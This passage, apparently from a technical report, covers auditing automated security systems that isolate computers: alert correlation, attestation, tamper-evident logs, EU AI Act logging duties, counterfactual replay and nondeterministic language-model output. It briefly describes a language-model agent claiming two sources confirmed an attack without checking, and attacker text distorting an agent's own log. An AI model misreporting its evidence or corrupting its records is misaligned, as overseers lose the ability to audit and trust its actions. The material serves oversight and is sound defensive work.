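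The calculation is easiest with odds. Odds of 1 to 10,000 mean one compromised machine for every 10,000 healthy ones. An alert multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that alert on a compromised machine divided by the chance of it on a healthy one. For two alerts:

odds afterwards = odds before × ratio of alert A × ratio of alert B among machines that already have alert A

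Attacks are rare, so the odds that a machine is compromised might start at, for example, 1 to 10,000. If each alert on its own is 1,000 times as likely on a compromised machine as on a healthy one, alert A raises the odds to 1 to 10, a chance of about 9%. If alert B is independent of A, it multiplies the odds by 1,000 again, to 100 to 1, a chance of about 99%.

If both alerts come from one event, such as a suspicious command that two detectors read, any machine that raises A will also raise B, whether or not it is compromised. The likelihood ratio of B given A is then 1, and the chance that the machine is compromised stays at about 9%. An operator who isolated machines on this evidence would be wrong ten times out of eleven while believing the error rate was 1%.

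Most real pairs fall between these extremes. Suppose every compromised machine with alert A also raises B. If one in 100 healthy machines with alert A also raises B, the ratio is 100 and the chance that a machine with both alerts is compromised is about 91%. If half of them do, the ratio is 2 and the chance is about 17%. For the chance to reach 99%, no more than about one in 1,000 healthy machines with alert A can also raise B.

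In principle, anyone with past cases can measure that share by counting how many of the machines that falsely raised A also raised B. A single company will rarely have enough false alarms to do this. The vendor may, but its count will be accurate only if it labelled them correctly.

Both alerts at QNET apparently came from activity around one run of mshta.exe, so they are unlikely to be independent, although the correlation engine may have used other events too. An auditor would want the identifiers of the raw events behind each alert. If the two lists match, the alerts are interpretations of the same events by different methods, and the second adds no new observation.

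Separate sensors don't guarantee independent signals either. The bulk file migration would set off both a detector that counts renamed files and one that measures disk write speed. Kang and colleagues require two independent signs of ransomware, a rule that works only if no common harmless activity can cause both.

Independent signals can still coincide by chance. Cloudflare reports that its status page, hosted outside its own network, happened to go down during the outage, which led some staff to suspect that an attacker was targeting both the page and the network. The two failures had separate causes, neither of them an attack. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 allows for such coincidences but does not eliminate them, and across millions of machines some will happen every day.

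The four kinds of decision-maker differ in how they handle alerts that share a cause. A fixed rule that requires two alerts will count two, even if both come from one command. A classifier can learn that the alerts usually occur together and give the pair less weight, provided its training data includes false alarms with both. Whether a reinforcement-learning policy learns this depends on the simulator, which may generate each alert separately and so make them look more independent than they are. A language-model agent can look up the process behind each alert and find that it is the same one, but it can also write that two sources confirm the attack without checking.

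This arithmetic doesn't help much against provocation. In Enriquez's test, the calculation would have shown correctly that an intruder was almost certainly present, but not that the intruder wanted every account disabled.

### What the remedies catch

An intruder with full control of a computer may be able to silence or alter the sensor on it. More data from inside the machine cannot fix this weakness, but a sensor outside it, such as a network monitor, can help. If the machine's sensor reports no connections and the network monitor records hundreds, one of them is wrong. The comparison works less well for a laptop in a coffee shop, where the company has no monitor, and for encrypted traffic, where a monitor records the destination and volume but not the content. If both sensors take their list of criminal addresses from the same supplier, one stale entry will also cause both to mislabel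 traffic to that address.

Monitoring from outside Cloudflare's network narrowed the search for the cause of its outage to the servers, but did not find the cause itself. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from the monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports that the affected services were returning a type of error that indicates a failure inside the server, not trouble with the connection. This was evidence against a simple flood of traffic, which would tend to clog the connections, though some attacks make servers fail in the same way. Cloudflare's own review traced the failure to the feature file and the database permissions.

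Hardware attestation checks only whether a machine started the software it was supposed to. As the machine boots, each program computes a fingerprint of the next one before running it, and a security chip combines these fingerprints into a running total. A remote server then sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number and the total with a secret key, and the server compares the result with the value it expects. The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old, clean answer. If an intruder has replaced the EDR sensor with a doctored version, the total will differ from the expected one, provided the chain of fingerprints extends as far as the sensor.

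A correct total shows that the genuine sensor was loaded, but an intruder can still alter the program in memory after the measurement. Attestation also doesn't establish that the sensor's reports are true. It would have approved the software at Hatch and at Cloudflare, which was genuine in both cases. In Enriquez's test, too, genuine sensors could have reported real events. Nor does attestation protect against a sentence planted in a log, because a sound sensor will pass it on word for word.

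Change calendars, which list approved work, provide context that sensors lack. If the defence system can read them, it can discount the events that the work will cause. Mass renaming, for example, might normally be 1,000 times as likely on a compromised server as on a healthy one. During a migration, it happens on healthy servers too, so the ratio in the earlier calculation falls to about 1 and the alert is almost no evidence of a compromise.

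But a calendar lists only the changes people enter, not their unexpected consequences. An accurate entry for Hatch would have described a software update on a business computer, and the engineer who would have written it did not know that the update could reach the control system. Staff would not have predicted an oversized feature file from an entry for a permission change on a Cloudflare database, although the entry might have helped them find the cause sooner. Staff also often make urgent repairs before anyone has updated the calendar.

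A calendar can also help an intruder. If the defence ignores all renaming on a server between midnight and six, an intruder who encrypts the server's files during those hours is less likely to be detected. An operator can reduce this risk by listing the account, server, program and hours in each entry, and discounting only events that match all four. Ransomware that runs under another account during the migration would then still raise the alert at full strength.

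## What the record must contain and how it can be trusted

By the time anyone audits the isolation of a machine, staff have added entries to the change calendar, the blocklist's supplier has dropped some addresses, and the vendor may have replaced the detector. An auditor can't recover all of this earlier information from the live system, so the decision record has to contain copies of everything the system used, made at the time. Nobody should be able to alter those copies unnoticed, because an intruder, an operator or a vendor could gain from changing them.

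### What belongs in the record

| Item | What an auditor cannot answer without it |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs, as the system received them | Did the system read what the sensor recorded? |
| Context it looked up, such as blocklists, exemptions and planned changes | Could the system have found an innocent explanation? |
| Versions of the model, rules, prompts and customer settings | Which software decided, and has anyone changed it since? |
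| Scores and cut-offs | Was this a clear case or a marginal one? |
| Actions it considered and rejected | Did it weigh a milder step? |
| Commands, and the replies to them | Did the action take effect, and on the right machine? |
| Overrides and releases by staff | Who reversed the action, and on what grounds? |
| Synchronised times | Did the evidence arrive before the decision or after it? |

Inputs need particular care because what the system reads can differ from what a sensor sends. A laptop on a poor connection may deliver an event ten minutes late. If the record contains everything that had arrived by the evening, an auditor may think the system had evidence that arrived only after its decision. The record must also distinguish a reading of zero from a missing one, which the safety systems at the Hatch plant did not do.

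The record should contain the blocklist entry itself, with its date, because a link to the list is of little use once the supplier has edited it. It should also include searches that returned no results. In the hypothetical server migration, a note that the system had searched the change calendar and found nothing would point to whoever failed to enter the migration. Without that note, nobody could tell whether the system had searched at all.

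Scores help auditors judge whether a decision was justified. If a machine scored 0.951 against a cut-off of 0.95, a small error in one input could have changed the decision, which is much less likely at 0.999. A list of the actions the system rejected also helps. A fixed rule tied to a single action has no rejected actions, and its record should include a note to that effect, because a blank field could also mean that someone lost the data.

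When clocks disagree, a record can show events in the wrong order. QNET's machine went from first alert to isolation in 128 seconds. If its clock had been three minutes fast and a server had timestamped the isolation command, the alert would appear to come after the isolation it caused. Setting the computers' clocks from a common source can limit this error, and the record can store both the time on the machine and the time each entry arrived.

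Staff actions are easy to record badly. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and versions miss many serious failures in work that people share with AI, such as unclear roles and oversight that nobody exercised. For example, an entry may show that an analyst released a laptop at 10:40 but not whether she did so because she had examined the evidence or because an angry manager had called her.

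The amount of material depends on the decision-maker:

- **Fixed rule:** The record needs the rule's text and the state it tested. For "two alerts within ten minutes", that means both alerts and their times.
- **Trained classifier:** The record needs the numbers that went into the score, because the list of alerts doesn't reveal that the software filled a gap with an average.
- **Reinforcement-learning policy:** The record needs the policy's full observation of the network and the value or probability it gave each action. If the policy chooses partly at random, the record also needs the random number, and if it has memory, the earlier observations.
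- **Language-model agent:** The record needs all the text the model read, in order, including its instructions and search results. If the software cut a long log to fit the model's limit, the record should contain the shortened version.

### What Microsoft Defender shows its customers

Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes what a customer can look up afterwards. The incident page has one tag for attack disruption and another for the type of threat, such as ransomware. It also has a graph of the attack that labels suspended users and contained devices. A separate Action center lists what Defender and the staff did.

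This covers the commands, their targets and their current status fairly well. The description does not mention scores, cut-offs, model versions or rejected actions. Customers can get closer to the raw events through Advanced Hunting, Defender's tool for searching telemetry. Prinos and Brush chose it partly because it preserves individual events in enough detail to match against an attacker's own log. When they did this for a study published in June 2026, they found that even the raw events were harder to interpret than they look.

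### The Horizon3.ai study

Prinos and Brush's laboratory had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine, arranged as a small company network with three domain controllers. A language model read the telemetry from NodeZero's last attack and chose Defender policies, setting each to block, log only or stay off. Software applied the choices, NodeZero attacked again, and the cycle repeated. In four paired experiments, Prinos and Brush compared Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Foundation-Sec-8B, a security model from Cisco. The models only chose settings, while Defender's own automatic response ran alongside them at its default level of full automation.

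Over nine days, the researchers ran 20 attacks and collected about 2,388 attacker actions and 207,000 Defender alerts. In six of the eight trials, the models settled on the same three policies. The paper's three lessons about Defender's telemetry matter more here than its comparison of the models.

**Microsoft designed the telemetry for analysts rather than for measurement.** When one of these blocking rules fires on a process, Advanced Hunting reports that process at most once an hour, stamped with the time of the first occurrence, so forty blocks in an hour could leave one entry. A rule against stealing stored credentials fired 55 times while NodeZero made 370 attempts, and a rule against remote commands fired 47 times while it made 66. For both rules, no block was logged within 60 seconds of a matching attack. The rules may have missed the attacks, or they may have stopped them and Defender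 reported the blocks under an earlier time.

The researchers had to examine the process behind each entry to tell these explanations apart. Most of the credential rule's entries, 38 of 55, came from svchost.exe, an ordinary Windows program that runs system services. That is 69%, although the paper elsewhere gives 89%. By contrast, at least 19 of the 47 remote-command entries involved processes that NodeZero had started. An auditor who only counted entries would have misjudged both rules.

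Some entries were missing from Defender's telemetry. NodeZero logged 15 occasions when its code reached a machine but something stopped it from running. The telemetry had a matching block within five minutes for 13 of them and nothing for the other two. Fifteen cases are too few to give a reliable rate of missing entries.

**Total block counts don't show which component acted.** In the 16 attacks that followed the models' choices, the rules the models had deployed accounted for 51 of 4,758 recorded blocks, about 1%. Defender's automatic response produced the rest. The rules' true share was probably higher, because Defender limits how often it reports their blocks but not how often it reports its own account containments. The share also varied widely, and in one trial the rules accounted for five of the seven blocks. Someone who saw only the totals could have credited a language model with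 blocks that Defender made by itself.

**Defender's behaviour changed during the experiment.** A baseline attack on 18 May produced 111 account-containment events. Another on 20 May, with the same lab and settings, produced 991, and new types of containment appeared in the same period. Microsoft may have changed something, but alerts left over from earlier runs could also have contributed, because the researchers did not fully clean up between runs until later. Recording the software version and the machine's risk score with each decision would help an auditor tell these explanations apart.

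Containment was also selective. Defender contained essentially one account, the one NodeZero used to get in, and did not contain the administrator accounts that NodeZero also used. Outsiders can't find out why. Prinos and Brush note, as background to their experiments, that operators can set automation levels and exempt accounts but can't see how the classifier reached any particular containment decision. Their remark is about accounts, not isolated machines, but nothing in Microsoft's description of its results pages suggests that isolation is different.

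Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero. The company benefits if customers conclude that they can't judge their defences from the defences' own reports and need a simulated attacker. The study also used NodeZero's log as the standard for what really happened. It covers one product, one attacker and one small network, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The hourly limit on reports is better supported, because Microsoft documents it.

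### How a hash chain exposes changes

Even a complete record is weak evidence if someone could have edited it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a small edit gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the one before. If H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint stored with entry i, then:

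h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

The value h(0) is a fixed starting point, such as a row of zeros. Suppose a system isolates a laptop whose score was below the cut-off, and someone later changes the recorded score from 0.71 to 0.91 to hide the mistake. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recomputed after the edit |
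|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10, two alerts on laptop 12 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03:40, score 0.71, cut-off 0.90 | a903 | 2fd8 |
| 3 | 14:03:52, isolate laptop 12 | 51bd | e640 |

If the forger edits only the score, entry 2 no longer matches its stored fingerprint, a903. Replacing a903 with 2fd8 fixes entry 2 but breaks entry 3, whose fingerprint depends on entry 2's. The forger has to replace entry 3's fingerprint too, which produces a consistent chain ending in e640. An auditor who recorded the original final fingerprint, 51bd, will notice the difference, but one who sees the log for the first time will not. A hash chain therefore needs either a secret that the forger lacks or a copy of the latest fingerprint held by someone else.

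### Keys that a machine destroys

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, use a secret. Their method protects a log on a machine that an intruder may take over, with help from a trusted server elsewhere. It works as follows:

1. The machine and the server agree on a starting key.
2. For each new entry, the machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a short code from the new fingerprint. Nobody can produce the right code without that key.
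3. The machine hashes the key to get the next one and permanently destroys the old one.

An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501. Hashing can't feasibly be reversed, so the intruder can't work out the earlier keys and use them to forge the codes on earlier entries. Cryptographers call this forward security. The server knows the starting key, so it can compute all the later keys and check every code.

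The intruder can still delete old entries but can't write convincing replacements, so the server detects the gap the next time the machine connects. To prevent deletion, a company would need a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll, an early hunter of computer intruders, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

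The method doesn't protect anything the machine writes after the takeover, because from then on the intruder controls what goes into the log. This is a serious limit for EDR, because the most important entries often date from the minutes when hostile code was already running, as at QNET. Those entries still have some value if the code had only an ordinary user's rights and couldn't alter the sensor.

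Schneier and Kelsey also point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection can avoid most of the problem by sending each entry to the server immediately. EDR sensors usually have such a connection, and isolating the machine leaves it open. The keys would be most useful on a laptop that has been offline for a day.

### Hash trees and outside witnesses

A trusted server does not help when the dispute is about the server's owner. If a customer claims that a vendor's software isolated a machine without good reason, the vendor may hold the only full record. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest.

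The log-keeper stores the records' fingerprints in a tree. With eight records, the log-keeper hashes each record to get its fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs to get four, then two, then one, called the root. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the log-keeper supplies the record and three fingerprints: those of record 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The auditor uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the one the log-keeper signed earlier.

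The saving grows as the log gets longer. For 80 million events, the auditor needs only about 27 levels of the tree. Crosby and Wallach report that their prototype produced a 3 KB proof, whereas a simple chain might require 800 MB. The log-keeper can also prove that today's tree contains everything in last month's tree, in the same order. A vendor that had rewritten last month's records could not produce that proof.

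Both proofs require someone outside the vendor to hold the earlier roots. This witness could be the customer, an insurer or a regulator. A dishonest vendor might show the customer one history and the regulator another, so the witnesses must compare roots, or the vendor must publish each root where everyone can see it. At least one witness must be honest. Someone must also carry out the checks, or tampering will go unnoticed.

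Computing load is a weak reason for a vendor to refuse. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. Raw telemetry from millions of machines would far exceed that rate, but decision records are much rarer. Microsoft's 81,000 account containments a month average roughly two a minute. Privacy rules that require deletion aren't a strong objection either, because Crosby and Wallach's design lets a log-keeper remove old events under an agreed policy and prove that it removed nothing else.

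### False entries, missing entries and second copies

None of these methods can establish that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system wrote an entry for every decision. If a program isolates a laptop and crashes before logging the action, the chain remains intact but contains no record of the isolation.

If a sensor numbers its events before sending them, a jump from 811 to 813 shows that one was lost on the way, but an event the sensor never recorded leaves no gap. To find such an omission, an auditor has to compare the log with something the system didn't produce, such as the employee's call to the help desk or a network switch's record of when the laptop stopped sending traffic. Prinos and Brush could identify the two missing blocks only because NodeZero kept its own log.

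The system that decides on shutdowns shouldn't write the only copy of its record. An intruder who controls that system could falsify both the decision and the evidence, and an ordinary bug could corrupt them. The risk is greatest with a language-model agent, which may summarise its own actions in text and leave things out. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, lists the log among the places an attacker can reach. Text that the attacker controls can distort the log, which the agent may read again in a later session. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments, but an agent that reads hostile text and writes its own log is clearly exposed to this attack.

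A separate program can record everything that enters the model and every command that leaves it, and store the record where the agent has no write permission. Kang and colleagues require such a store. The same arrangement takes fewer resources for a rule engine, a classifier or a reinforcement-learning policy, because the inputs are smaller. The machine that carries out the isolation can also keep its own log, so that the auditor can compare the commands issued with the actions enforced.

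### Whether EU law requires such a record

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. A security product that isolates office computers is almost certainly not one of them.

The relevant entry, point 2 of the Act's Annex III, covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. A recital guides interpretation and is not itself a rule, but this exclusion quite clearly applies to an ordinary EDR product.

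It is less clear which systems at industrial sites are covered. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication network for intruders and alerts staff. The Commission notes that this system works independently of the equipment that controls the physical grid. The page includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdown procedures. None of the page's examples is a system that isolates machines on its own.

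A defence system that can cut off the computer controlling a water pump falls between these examples. Its vendor could say that its only purpose is cybersecurity. A regulator could reply that it also protects the pump from physical damage, so it is not "solely" for cybersecurity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists six safety functions that would bring a system within scope. One is preventing physical harm by directly protecting the infrastructure, and another is supervising another system that performs a safety function.

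If such a system did fall under point 2, its vendor might claim an exemption for AI that does only preparatory work. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would allow this for a tool that supplies general background, such as the rules relevant to a case, but not for one that produces a specific recommendation. An agent that fetched the site's isolation policy for an analyst might therefore qualify, but one that advised isolating a particular controller would not.

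For covered systems, the duties are looser than the list at the start of this section. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring the system in operation. The article itemises minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where they include times of use and matched input data. It does not mention scores, cut-offs, rejected actions or protection against tampering.

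Articles 19 and 26, as adopted in 2024, require the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. With a cloud-based product, the vendor may control most of the logs, so the deployer's duty could cover very little. Six months would cover the average investigation at the supercomputing centre (53 days) but not the longest (253 days).

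Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and that decision significantly affects them, but it excludes the systems in point 2. An employee who lost access because a point 2 system isolated a control-room computer would therefore have no claim under this article.

These duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the Commission issued its draft guidelines on 19 May. They are not binding, but the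 firm expects authorities to use them as a benchmark and a final version to appear before the duties start.

### Official guidance in the United States and elsewhere

Official guidance addresses some of the same issues but creates no legal duty. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and other countries' agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to test AI models continually, have people oversee them and make sure equipment can fail safely. This advice is most relevant to the water-pump case, where isolating a machine by mistake could have physical effects.

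The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a preliminary draft of its *Cyber AI Profile* in the same month. The voluntary profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Automatic isolation belongs to the second area.

NIST's older catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is more specific about logs. Each log entry should record the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything involved. A stricter, optional control is to store the log on a physically different system from the one under audit. An isolation record that met these requirements would show which laptop the software disconnected, when, and on whose command, but it could still omit the score,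 the cut-off and the evidence behind the verdict.

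## Whether the recorded signals caused the decision

A complete and unaltered record of an isolation may list forty signals, and the system might have made the same decision without most of them. An auditor can find out which ones mattered by running the system again. A replay runs the same software on the recorded inputs to see whether it makes the same decision. A counterfactual test repeats the replay with one or more inputs changed to see whether the decision changes.

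### How to run a decision again

1. Restore the versions of the model, rules, prompts and customer settings that were in force at the time.
2. Restore what the system looked up, such as that day's blocklist and change calendar. This includes the machine's accumulated risk score, since Prinos and Brush saw Defender's response vary between attacks on the same settings.
3. Run the software on the recorded inputs, with its commands disconnected so that it can't isolate anything.
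4. Compare the verdict, score and action with the originals. If they differ, find out why before going on.
5. Change one input, and let the software recompute everything that depends on it.
6. Run it again and compare the result with the unchanged replay.

An invented rule shows what these steps can establish. The software isolates a machine if it has a new outbound connection (C) and at least one of two alerts (A or B). A flags a suspicious command, and B flags a new program set to run at startup. In this example, all three signals were present, and the software isolated the machine.

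The replay gives the same decision, so the record is sufficient to reproduce it, but that doesn't show the decision was justified. The connection might have gone to a printer company's update server, and a rule this crude would still isolate the machine every time.

A successful replay also does not prove that the record is complete. If alert A were missing from the log, alerts B and C would still satisfy the rule, and the replay would succeed. A failed replay is more informative on this point, because it means something in the inputs, the stored context or the software differs from the original.

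### When removing one alert changes nothing

| Signals left in the replay | Decision |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | Isolate |
| B and C | Isolate |
| A and C | Isolate |
| A and B | Leave connected |
| C alone | Leave connected |

Courts commonly use a "but-for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. By this test, C caused the isolation and neither alert did. The last row of the table shows that the software does not isolate machines merely for opening a new connection, but an auditor who removed signals only one at a time could conclude that it does.

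The difficulty is overdetermination, which means that more than one set of conditions was enough to produce the result. A minimal sufficient set is a group of signals that is enough for the decision, but only if none is missing. Here there are two such sets, A with C and B with C. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a similar test, known as NESS, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. By this test, A, B and C are all causes. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the test agrees with a more formal definition of causation that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

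That definition now exists in three versions, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares. All of them describe a case as a set of variables linked by equations. For the invented rule, the equation is:

isolation = C and (A or B)

The auditor then changes a suspected cause and recalculates the outcome, sometimes while holding other variables at chosen values. The versions differ in which values the auditor may choose.

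The 2001 and 2005 versions let the auditor set other variables to values they did not actually have, subject to some further conditions. If the auditor supposes that B was absent, removing A would have prevented the isolation, so A is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is B. The 2015 version lets the auditor hold other variables only at their actual values. With B still present, removing A makes no difference, so A alone is not a cause. Removing both alerts does prevent the isolation, so A and B together are a cause and each is "part of a cause". Under all three versions, C is a cause by itself.

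Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number based on the 2001 version:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the suspected cause. The isolation already depends on C, so N is 0 and C's degree is 1. It depends on A only after the auditor removes B, and on B only after the auditor removes A, so for each of them N is 1 and the degree is 1/2. The degrees add up to 2, so unlike Shapley values, which divide a fixed total, they are not shares of the decision.

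A signal can have a low degree of responsibility even when the evidence is strong. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, each supporter of a candidate who wins 6–5 has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, each has a degree of only 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one vote could change the result. The same arithmetic applies to a defence system that isolates a machine when at least six of eleven detectors fire. Eleven detectors firing would normally be stronger evidence than six, but each one's degree would be 1/6 instead of 1.

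The results also depend on how the auditor describes the case. Suppose the auditor adds variables for three routes to isolation: A without B, B without A, and both together. Under the 2015 version, A then becomes a cause in its own right, even though the software hasn't changed. Halpern defends this, arguing that including the routes implies that the auditor cares which one produced the result. But in a lawsuit, each side's expert could pick the variables that suited the client. Halpern also acknowledges that he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right. An auditor can avoid much of this dispute by reporting the minimal sufficient sets and the result of each test, which don't depend on the definition a court prefers.

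The order of the alerts can matter too. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the description includes whose rock hit the bottle, all three versions count only Suzy's throw as a cause. Likewise, if A arrived five seconds before B and the software isolated the machine immediately, only A and C caused the isolation. The auditor can establish this only if the record includes which alert triggered the command.

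### The two engines at QNET

At QNET, the order of the alerts doesn't help, because both of Defender's engines fired in the same second. Microsoft says that its pipeline correlated the two alerts but not whether either would have been enough. At least three arrangements fit the published account:

| How the pipeline may have worked | Without the suspicious-command alert | Without the correlation engine's verdict |
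|---|---|---|
| Either was enough | Isolate | Isolate |
| It needed both | Leave connected | Leave connected |
| Only the correlation engine's verdict counted | Isolate | Leave connected |

Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 under the first arrangement and 1 under the second. Under the third, the suspicious-command alert had no influence on the decision, although it appears prominently in Microsoft's timeline.

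The correlation engine may have read the other engine's alert, which complicates the test. If an auditor deletes that alert and reruns everything, the correlation engine's verdict might disappear too. If the auditor instead keeps the recorded verdict, the test measures only the alert's direct effect on the decision. Both results are useful, provided the auditor reports which test produced them.

Counterfactual tests could also show whether Microsoft's three background facts, such as the absence of any movement to other machines, influenced the decision. An auditor could add signs of movement to the inputs and rerun the pipeline. If it then chose a different response, the absence of movement had influenced the choice of isolation. If the response stayed the same, the fact might still have mattered in combination with another one, so the auditor would have to vary them together before concluding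 that it was only part of a description written afterwards. Microsoft says the playbook ran "with full audit logging", but the auditor would need the pipeline itself to run these tests, not just a log of the playbook's actions.

### Rules, classifiers and reinforcement-learning policies

An auditor can replay a fixed rule exactly, on paper if the rule is short. The minimal sufficient sets follow directly from the rule's text. But the replay covers only the rule, so if alert A came from a trained classifier, the auditor must replay that classifier separately to learn why A fired.

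A classifier with the same weights and inputs gives the same score, apart from small rounding differences between computers that matter only near the cut-off. The main obstacle to replaying a decision is getting the version of the classifier that made it. Microsoft keeps revising its detectors, and a replay on the current one would show only whether today's software would isolate the machine. The customer usually doesn't have the model, so the vendor has to keep old versions and either run the tests or let someone else run them.

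Removing an input from a classifier is also harder. In the earlier example, a classifier isolated a machine running known malware at 3 a.m. because of the hour. An auditor can't delete the hour, but can set it to noon. If the score then falls below the cut-off, the isolation depended on the hour. The auditor can then restore the hour and remove the malware alert. If the classifier still isolates the machine, the malware alert made no difference by itself.

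Some changes produce inputs that no real machine would generate, such as a malware alert with no running program behind it. The classifier was not trained on inputs like this, so its score may mean little. It is safer to change the raw event and recompute everything derived from it. The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of signals. Thirty signals allow 30 single removals, 435 removals of pairs, and more than a billion combinations in all. Chockler and Halpern prove that calculating degrees of responsibility is computationally hard in general, so an auditor of a large classifier will usually have to test a selection of the combinations.

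A reinforcement-learning policy acts repeatedly, and each action can change what it observes next. Suppose a policy blocks a port at step 12 and isolates the machine at step 40. An auditor can replay step 40 from the recorded observation, the policy's memory and any random number it used. Testing the effect of a different event at step 12 is harder, because the policy might then not have blocked the port, the intruder might have taken another route, and the later observations would no longer apply. The auditor can keep those observations anyway, which tests what the policy responds to, but the resulting history may be impossible. The auditor can instead generate new observations in a simulator, but the answer then depends on how realistically the simulated intruder behaves.

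Repeated observations also cause overdetermination. Chockler and Halpern consider a program that must meet a condition at least once during a run. If it meets the condition in three states, each state has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Similarly, if a policy isolates a machine after seeing suspicious traffic at any step, deleting one of three such observations would not change the decision.

If the policy chooses partly at random, the auditor should report the change in probability as well as the change in action. Suppose the policy draws a random number between 0 and 1 and isolates the machine if the number is below 0.60, the probability it assigned to isolation. The recorded number was 0.55, so it isolated the machine. Without alert A, the probability drops to 0.50, and the same random number leaves the machine connected. By the but-for test, A caused this isolation, but it raised the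 chance of isolation by only ten percentage points.

### Why a language model's output can vary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network scores every possible token and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should always produce the same text, but in practice the text often differs between runs.

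This happens because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

In September 2025, Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*. As quoted by Willison (2025), the post attributes most of the variation in a model's output for the same input to changes in server load, disputing the common explanation that parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how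 the chip divides up its additions. An auditor who resubmits an agent's exact input when the server is less busy may therefore get different text from what the agent wrote.

A tiny change in one token's score can change the text a model produces. In one test in *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), a token's score at step 280 fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which put a different token first, and the text diverged from there. The researchers traced the variation to a particular software routine. The model was processing only one request at the time, so processing a request by itself doesn't guarantee an exact replay either.

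LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of SGLang, a program for running language models. In 50 trials at different batch sizes, one prompt produced three or four distinct outputs, depending on the software routine in use. A harder test with prompts of different lengths produced up to 18 distinct outputs. Many such differences affect only the wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing the load alone changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems, or 2.5%. Qi and colleagues report that 2 of 188 requests, about 1%, led to a different function call. This is the closest comparison, because an agent would isolate a machine through a function call. Neither the maths test nor the function-call test used security data.

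### The cost of repeatable output

Software can force the additions into an order that doesn't depend on the batch. Thinking Machines reported a slowdown of 61.5% with this method, and LMSYS reduced it to an average of 34.35%. With temperature above zero, LMSYS's version also takes a seed, a starting number that fixes the random choices, so the decision record needs to include the seed. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a shared batch needed repeatable output, the whole batch, including other users' requests, had to use the slower method, and its throughput fell by 56%.

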